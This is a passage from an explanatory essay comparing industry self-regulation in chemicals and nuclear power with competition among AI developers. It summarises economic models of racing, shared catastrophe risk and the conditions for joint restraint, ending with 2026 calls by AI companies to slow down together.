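They also measured how much one firm's accident harms other firms. They tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% in the late 1980s and was negligible after Responsible Care began.

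Other things also changed during those years, so the dates alone do not prove that the programme made the difference. But the improvement came because accidents at member companies began to do less harm to everyone else, which fits the idea that the programme was responsible. Members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members, so companies that stayed out benefited without contributing. Jennifer Nash observed in a National Academies volume that this is a common problem for trade associations.

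*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* describes an industry's reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good, which depends on the worst performer. Suppose 25 companies each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and a 26th has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one accident is about 12%. If the 25 careful companies eliminated their own risk entirely, it would still be 10%. If they instead brought the careless company up to their standard, it would fall to 2.6%, so they have good reason to spend money on making that company's plant safer.

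Fishers who deplete a stock catch less, whatever anyone thinks of them, but chemical companies can repair their reputation through advertising and plant tours while polluting as much as before. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), thought this might explain why Responsible Care achieved so little.

### Responsible Care

A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Canadian producers launched Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

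The association made the programme a condition of membership for its about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices in all. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, which meant looking after a product throughout its life.

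The codes listed practices that companies had to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any for this by the time King and Lenox wrote.

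Such a programme could still have worked. Executives met often, and those from lagging companies might have felt embarrassed in front of their peers. Members could also have adopted new values or learned cheaper ways to cut waste. But some companies could have joined and done nothing, using their membership to look as responsible as everyone else.

To find out which happened, King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that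 figure.

Members had higher emissions than similar companies outside the programme, and they did not improve faster. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the results don't establish that the programme made members worse. This stricter test also relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

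The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. The programme may have turned public attention towards companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The codes covered more than emissions, so members may have done better on accidents or emergency planning.

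### Why weak programmes attract poor performers

Adverse selection occurs when an offer appeals most to the people its makers least want. Suppose the badge costs any company 5 a year in paperwork. If it saves a clean company 4 in protests and lawsuits and a dirty one 20, only the dirty company will join.

Now suppose the association admits only companies that pass an outside audit, and the dirty company would have to spend 30 to pass. Customers learn to trust the badge and reward each member with business worth 10. The clean company gains 9 by joining. The dirty one would lose 5, so it stays out.

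King and Lenox's evidence fits part of this account. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, but those that joined after 1990 were much like the existing members, so polluters did not rush to join. Many of the 130 members in their 1990 sample had presumably belonged to the association before it adopted the programme. They may have joined for its lobbying and then had no reason to leave when the codes proved undemanding.

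An industry association needs to bring in the worst performers and make them improve, because a company it excludes can still have an accident that damages everyone's reputation. It therefore needs penalties as well as an entrance test.

Responsible Care later changed. King and Lenox reported that industry leaders were publicly admitting disappointment and that the programme was moving towards checks by outsiders. But in October 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that the programme still had no enforcement mechanism, although one member, Georgia-Pacific, considered it effective. According to *Environmental Ethics*, a critical essay on the programme, the industry abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006. The comparison covers only 1987–96, so it cannot show whether later versions worked better.

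### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The president's commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey stricter public ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee", a phrase the political scientist Joseph Rees adapted for the title of his account, *Hostages of Each Other*.

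They had money at stake as well as reputation. The commentator Jack Devanney argues that the accident made operators realise that federal nuclear liability law in effect had them insuring each other.

The best outside description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

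INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. Between 10% and 15% of sites got a 3 or a 4, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

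The utilities' mutual insurer also charged less for sites with high grades. It required every site to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever tried the second option. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing its cover, which is a powerful selective incentive in Olson's sense.

INPO showed its influence most clearly at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other utilities learned that they had to take INPO seriously. However,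 the episode took more than three years, and the shutdown order came from a public regulator.

INPO has since made its penalties more explicit. Its own section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) describes steps that resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions. A poorly performing plant gets closer monitoring and help from its peers. If the company does not respond, INPO goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and may finally suspend the company's membership. The insurer receives copies of the inspection reports. If a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it.

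### Doubts about INPO's record

The Deepwater Horizon commission thought INPO had helped make nuclear power safer. Since the 1980s, automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen considerably and radiation safety had improved sixfold on one measure. But every American nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout.

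*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides evidence that the regulator mattered. Reactors that went through a longer review before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer events, after controlling for many other differences between reactors. This is a correlation, but it makes it hard to give INPO all the credit.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the most embarrassing case for both bodies. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. An NRC team quoted in Nuclear Engineering International found that signs of the corrosion had been there since at least 1998. INPO's inspection cycle should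 have brought its teams to the plant during those years.

*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force blamed the owner, the NRC and the wider industry for not following up on earlier experience at other plants. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, NRC staff had prepared an emergency order to close the plant for inspection in late 2001, but senior officials held it back, partly to avoid hurting the company's finances. Two sets of inspectors therefore protect less than they seem to if both can miss the same warning or are reluctant to impose the same costly measures.

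The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders would find it hard to settle this because INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential. INPO says plant staff would not speak frankly otherwise. That may be true, but the confidentiality also means that much of the favourable evidence comes from INPO and people close to it.

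### Two programmes compared

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 180 members, in an industry with well over 1,000 firms | 26 utilities in 2011, covering every US nuclear plant |
| Shared fate | Public reputation and the threat of new rules | The same, plus shared insurance and liability |
| Competition | Many members sold competing products | Mostly separate regional markets |
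| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams of experts and peers every two years |
| Penalties | Informal pressure, and expulsion that the association never used | Grades shown to fellow executives, higher premiums, possible suspension |
| Public regulator | Regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes | Could close a plant, and heard from INPO about serious problems |

INPO had the advantage in every row, so these two cases can't show which difference mattered most. King and Lenox report that Rees emphasized the small number of companies, the limited competition between them, and the presence of the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

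Competition can weaken self-policing by raising the cost of safety. Suppose a company would lose $10 million by closing a plant for repairs, but its peers and insurer can make it lose $20 million if it refuses. It will close the plant. If customers would also leave for a rival during the closure, costing the company another $30 million, closing would cost $40 million in total, and the threat of losing $20 million would no longer be enough to make it close.

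Competition also makes companies reluctant to let each other inspect their operations. In his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, discussed why other industries had not copied it. He listed several differences, including that nuclear utilities were regional and competed less, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. The head of the federal offshore drilling agency raised the same problem for oil, where inspectors on loan from one company might see another's confidential technology.

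Some utilities now compete in the same areas. INPO reports that they still share safety information, which members may not use for commercial advantage, but keep data on power markets to themselves. This suggests that some competition is compatible with peer inspection. But INPO was already decades old and tied to the insurance system when it had to cope with competition, and maintaining an established body is easier than persuading rivals to create one.

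A lack of competition is not enough to make self-regulation work. After political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, electric utilities relied on a voluntary plan for storing it, which was not backed by a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2008 a dam holding the ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons.

Offshore drilling also suggests that public regulation is important. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked on oil and gas rigs was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* quotes the commission's co-chair, William Reilly, as saying that INPO complements government but does not substitute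 for it.

INPO's history is therefore good evidence that a small group of companies with similar technology and mostly separate customers can police each other when a regulator backs them. It is much weaker evidence about companies that keep their technology secret and race to win the same customers.

### Cartels and closed doors

An organisation strong enough to enforce safety rules could also use them to raise prices. In the earlier example of an exclusive group, all five firms took in more money when each cut its output by a fifth. A rule that every plant must run at 80% of capacity would raise their revenue in the same way, whether or not it prevented accidents.

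The two motives are hard to separate in the case of hotel owners at Niagara Falls. Paul Ingram and Crist Inman found in 1996 that the owners had limited development that threatened the view, and that nearby hotels became more likely to survive. Barnett and King cite this as successful protection of a commons, which it may well be. But limits on development can also mean fewer new hotels, which would benefit existing ones even if nobody cared about the view.

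Joint rules can also keep small firms out unintentionally. If compliance costs every company $1 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales and 20% for a newcomer with $5 million. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, four of the largest oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared system for containing blown-out wells. Membership was open and non-members could buy the service, but smaller producers still worried about cost and access. Many took an interest in a cheaper rival system with less capacity.

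The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could in principle be very effective at keeping new operators out, since a plant can hardly get insurance without it. INPO says it instead runs programmes to recruit new operators and help them start up safely. But existing utilities with separate markets have little reason to fear a newcomer, so INPO's conduct is a poor guide to what direct competitors would do with the same power.

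Industry bodies have also written rules that were too weak. The American Petroleum Institute set technical standards for drilling while lobbying for the oil industry. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. The government then adopted many of these standards as federal regulations. INPO does not lobby, so it avoids the conflict between setting an industry's safety standards and lobbying for it.

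American antitrust law, which guards against cartels, also makes self-policing harder. It often prevents a trade association from punishing members that break a joint agreement, and King and Lenox thought this was one reason Responsible Care had so little force. Oil executives wanted assurances that a joint safety effort would not lead to antitrust claims.

King and Lenox suggested leaving penalties to "informed outsiders", such as a public regulator or an independent certifier, who would have less reason than a competitor to use penalties for commercial advantage. Campaign groups and the press could add pressure by publishing how each company performs. All of these groups would need reliable information about individual companies. King and Lenox had it only because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible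 in many other industries.

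## AI competition as a collective action problem

Developers of advanced AI compete for the same customers and keep much of their technology secret, whereas American nuclear operators, who inspect one another's plants, had mostly separate markets and few trade secrets. Researchers have modelled competition among AI developers since at least 2013. In most of their models, rivals take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ in how much of the extra risk comes from a danger the developers share and how much from a prize only one of them can win.

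### How the argument reached AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

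Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

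*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1.

When *μ* and the enmity *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Information also increases the risk of disaster, from 50% to 67%, if two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1 learn their own capabilities or everyone's.

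Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, treated such races as one kind of "multipolar trap", in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value, and those who refuse fall behind. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination keep these traps in check, but Alexander expected technology to weaken all three. The essay's examples range from arms races to cancer cells, so it is more useful for recognising a trap than for predicting whether a particular group can escape one.

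*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that would help AI companies overcome their collective action problem: trust between developers, a large gain from joint cooperation, a small loss for a company that shows restraint when others don't, a small gain from exploiting other companies' restraint, and a large loss if everyone defects.

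Apart from trust, these factors are the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone, a company does better by defecting however much it trusts its rival. If the payoff for defecting alone falls from 5 to 2, a company can expect to do better by cooperating whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

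Competition can also reduce human control when it has no end point. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. AI that can replace people weakens this dependence, and competition speeds up the replacement. A company whose staff review every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI decide, so it may lose business. A government that keeps officials in charge may fear falling behind a rival state. Each may drop its human checks even if it would prefer that everyone kept them.

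This argument applies once a check costs a company more than the errors it prevents would cost it. Until then, a company that drops its checks mostly hurts itself. But the errors may also harm other people, so a check can be worth keeping for society long after it stops saving the company money.

### What the developers share

AI developers share several things, and they are not all the same type of good.

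| What developers share | Type of good | How one developer can damage it or free ride |
|---|---|---|
| A low risk of catastrophe | Public good | Building a dangerous system |
| Public trust in AI | Common-pool resource | Causing an accident that makes people distrust every developer |
| Published safety research | Public good | Using other companies' findings while keeping its own secret |
| The general practice of keeping human checks | Public good | Dropping its own checks while others keep theirs |

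A low risk of catastrophe is a public good because nobody can stop a careless company from benefiting from it, and one company's safety doesn't reduce another's. The level of risk also depends heavily on the worst performer, as the chemical industry's reputation did, because nine careful developers can't make up for a tenth that releases a catastrophic system.

Rules can change what type of good something is. Suppose a government allowed the industry as a whole to impose a risk of at most 1% a year. That allowance would be a common-pool resource, since a company that used half of it would leave less for the others. The government could then divide it into quotas, as it might with a catch of fish.

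Public trust in AI is already closer to a fishery, because it is hard to stop any company from benefiting from it and each scandal leaves less for everyone else. A hospital that has had good results with one company's AI may be readier to try another's, even if the other company is a careless newcomer.

Human checks are harder to classify because their benefits are partly private and partly shared. A reviewer who catches a billing error mainly helps the company that pays them, while one who blocks the release of a dangerous system also protects competitors and the public. Developers share the general practice of checking. They all benefit from it whether or not they contribute, and one company's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The practice resembles the rules that protect a fishery, which are a public good even though the fish are a common-pool resource.

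A village can protect its pasture by keeping outsiders' cattle off it, but expelling a developer from an AI safety association does not protect the other members from that developer's systems. The expelled company also still benefits from the precautions that members take.

### Why small groups find it easier

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) asked when AI researchers would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. Their model has 100 researchers who work in groups, such as laboratories. A researcher who follows a guideline gives up a fraction *c* of their resources. If too few members of a group follow it, then with probability *r* every member of that group loses a fraction *m* of their resources. Researchers act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. They tend to copy others who are doing better, and occasionally change their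 behaviour at random.

A researcher's choice changes the result only if the group is otherwise exactly one person short. Following the guideline therefore pays if

(chance of being the deciding member) × *r* × *m* > *c*.

Suppose *r* × *m* is 0.5, at least half of the group must follow the guideline, and each other member is equally likely to follow it or not.

| Group size | Followers needed | Chance of being the deciding member | Highest cost worth paying |
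|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 19% |
| 20 | 10 | 18% | 9% |

The gap between small and large groups is much wider when few people cooperate to begin with. If each of the others has only a 10% chance of following the guideline, a member of a group of five has about a 5% chance of deciding the result. In a group of 20, the chance is about 1 in 31,000, so almost any sacrifice is too large to be worthwhile. Small groups can therefore start to cooperate by accident, and others can then see them doing well and copy them.

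Lower costs and a higher perceived risk also helped cooperation across the range of values LaCroix and Mohseni considered. They recommended starting with a few modest rules in laboratories or professional bodies instead of one demanding global code.

This advice best suits problems that a group can protect itself from by cooperating, as the model assumes. A laboratory may be able to protect itself from a scandal over biased software in this way, but not from a catastrophe caused by another laboratory. Preventing a catastrophe requires cooperation from every developer that could cause one. That group may still be small, but dividing it would not reduce the number of developers who need to cooperate. The model also assumes that everyone who agrees to follow a guideline does so, which leaves out most of the difficulty in an agreement between rivals.

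### A model with a shared danger and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

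A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. The three businesses are equal in value. A laboratory has a one in three chance of winning the prize if all three finish together, and a 55% chance if it finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals.

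Slower AI development gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability, but it also means spending more months at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge matters more than the added exposure, so delay reduces the danger.

Each month of delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25% because the payoff comes later. If a common rule slows all three laboratories equally, no laboratory's chance of winning the prize changes. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the period, by more than 0.25 percentage points.

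A laboratory that slows down alone also hurts its chance of the prize, which costs it another 2.5% a month. In addition, its delay reduces the danger only from its own AI, a third of the total. It will therefore accept another month only if the same delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least

3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percentage points.

This is 33 times what the common rule requires.

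| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own research, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize, but each counts only a third of its own danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

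The common rule nearly stops capability research at first. The takeoff still ends within six years because, under the model's assumptions, each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot of computing power.

More safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every laboratory spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same amount of safety research, a common rule lowers it to 4.1%. This is also why Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed. The accord, a voluntary pledge of September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

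### How much of the danger comes from the prize

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points. Making the prize independent of speed lowers it from 75% to 12% on its own, which is 91% of the possible improvement. This might suggest that the shared danger hardly matters.

But if each laboratory first starts to count all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the reward for speed can then lower it by only another 27 points. The contest now accounts for 39% of the total improvement. The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. The contest adds 2.5 to the monthly loss from delay, and ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the whole loss, including the contest's share.

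The split also depends on how dangerous the race is assumed to be.

| | Racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe | Racing carries a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest is thus the larger cause at the higher level of risk and the smaller cause at the lower level. The "over 90%" figure is correct only when the causes are removed in one particular order and one particular level of risk is assumed.

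Restraint by one company reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, and this 18-point drop is about 27% of what a common rule would achieve. If one company cuts to 10% instead, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

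All these inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on capability research. Gan therefore assumed the racing figures and used the model to calculate the 69 months and the 5.8%.

Some other assumptions matter even more. If time brought no new safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. If a race took less than about 13 months or carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, the laboratories would not choose the assumed 50% however strong the contest. A long delay may also be politically impossible, and with at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

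### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

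Once enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose five equal companies race to build AGI. There is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company 100, and if it doesn't happen, the winner gains 50. Even the winner expects to lose 25. A company that races has a 20% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 5 from the prize and lose 50 from the possible catastrophe, or −45 in total. If it drops out and the others continue just as dangerously, it expects −50. It therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

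This result complicates proposals to limit computing power. In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if there are few competitors, because companies can do more safety work, but more dangerous if there are many.

In Gan's model, too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. The reasons differ, because Gan gives each added laboratory its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed amount. The models' agreement is therefore some evidence that the result does not depend on a single set of assumptions. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Under those conditions only weak teams take risks, and extra teams make a weak team less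 likely to win.

Models differ on whether rivals follow when one company becomes more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can credibly commit to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with the businesses they would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

### When rivals will hold back

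Laboratories in Gan's model choose a speed once, but the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while current safety work can handle both companies' AI. Once either company's AI becomes too capable for it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at top speed or advance only as fast as safety does.

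Suppose a company's profit grows by 2 for each unit of capability it adds and falls by 1 for each unit its rival adds, both measured as proportional rates. Safety advances at half the companies' top speed. If both race instead of pacing, each adds an extra half unit of capability per period, and their profits grow faster by

0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

If the disaster rate beyond the safe level is a constant 0.4 per period, both companies prefer racing. Their behaviour may be terrible for everyone else, but they don't have a collective action problem with each other, so they would gain nothing from a voluntary agreement to pace.

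Suppose the disaster rate is 0.8. Both companies would prefer that they both pace. But a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its own growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is more than the risk it avoids, so racing is the best response to a rival who always races. Pacing can continue if each company expects the other to pace. This closely resembles an assurance game. Above a rate of 1, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a company whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

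These results assume that each company sees the other's progress immediately. But a developer can use a new model internally before the public learns of it. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3 per period, raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lets pacing survive a delay about seven times as long, because gaining a lead by cheating is more dangerous. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, no amount of openness helps sustain pacing.

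Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that openness makes restraint easier. The results differ because of what companies can do with the information. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that knows it faces a close rival can only cut safety. In the later model, a company can respond after its rival has moved, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Openness is therefore most useful alongside an agreement that rivals can enforce.

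### Why a race differs from a pasture

A herder who puts too many animals on a pasture gains an advantage for a season, but the other herders can remove it the next season by enlarging their own herds. By contrast, an AI developer that secretly speeds up may keep its better technology after its rivals find out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lead persists even if the rival then races at top speed, because both have the same top speed.

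In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of the two fishing crews earned 3 a season when both showed restraint. A crew that cheated earned 5 a season until the other crew noticed and retaliated, and 1 a season after that. If cheating goes unseen for *k* seasons and *d* is the weight a crew gives to next season's earnings, restraint holds when *d*^*k* ≥ 0.5, so the longer cheating goes unseen, the more weight crews must give to future earnings.

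Suppose instead that the cheat is a developer whose lead lets it earn 2 a season after its rival retaliates. Restraint now requires

3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*^*k*) + 2*d*^*k*,

or *d*^*k* ≥ 0.67. If the lead is worth 3 a season, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1, which is impossible because *d* is below 1. Even a very patient developer would cheat, and catching it after a single season would not be soon enough. The agreement would need to prevent the lead or take it away afterwards.

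Herders who agree on a total of 45 animals can divide the gain, but developers competing for a single prize can't all have it. Each developer would gain if the others left, much like the firms in Olson's exclusive groups. When they all speed up, their odds of winning stay the same while the danger grows.

Sharing the technology could remove the contest. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each would also consider the full danger from its research, because its findings would advance every laboratory. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. But even a short delay before publication would restore part of the advantage, some research would probably stay private, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

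The shorter leads are, the more closely AI competition resembles a shared pasture, so how long they last is an important factual question. The first company doesn't always win. As Askell and colleagues observe, a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear. But they note that AI development may be a race with no finishing line, and cite research suggesting that such races tend to end with one company dominant.

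### Customers and beliefs

Some of these models may exaggerate the problem because companies can profit from making safe products. Askell and colleagues set out the usual economic reasoning. Customers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. An accident can also damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits or new regulation. A company that expects to be in business for a long time therefore has good reason to be careful, whatever its competitors do.

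This argument is most convincing when the customer suffers the harm and can trace it to the product. A bank has a strong reason to avoid an AI system that leaks its clients' records. It has much less reason to pay extra for a system that is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. It would also struggle to verify that the system was safer, since even experts find it hard to explain how complex AI systems reach their decisions. Public concern does not solve this problem by itself. The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, but a customer who switches to a more cautious company's product hardly affects the industry's pace.

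The essay's title expresses a broader objection, that developers may prefer joint restraint even to winning. Whether they do depends on how dangerous they think the race is. If any racing brings a catastrophe with probability *p*, leaving both developers with 0, then under the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5 × (1 − *p*). This is less than the 3 from joint restraint if *p* is above 40%. Racing is still the better response to a rival who races, so the developers are then in an assurance game. The same reasoning could apply to states, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China.

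This works only if both sides believe the danger is high. Suppose one developer thinks *p* is 50% and the other thinks it is 10%. The optimist values racing alone at 4.5, more than the 3 from joint restraint, so it will race whatever the other does. The pessimist can see this. It now expects 0.5 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races as well, even though both would have preferred joint restraint.

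## Who may set rules for AI developers

In 2026, the leaders of several American AI companies said publicly that developers should slow down together. Four of Ostrom's conditions affect whether they can: the group must have a clear boundary, the people its rules affect must have a say in them, the government must let the group make rules, and the layers of authority must work together.

### Three calls for restraint

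Anthropic made the first call on 4 June, in *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that AI might soon design and build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's Claude models were already writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected to slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

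This was weaker than a promise. Anthropic was predicting what it would do if a slowdown could be reliably verified, which nobody could yet do. Its firmest undertaking, in a passage that Slashdot excerpted, was to research verification methods and help build them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2026) lists Anthropic's other conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Water users in West Basin also made their cuts conditional on others joining, but they had a contract to sign, and Anthropic did not offer one.

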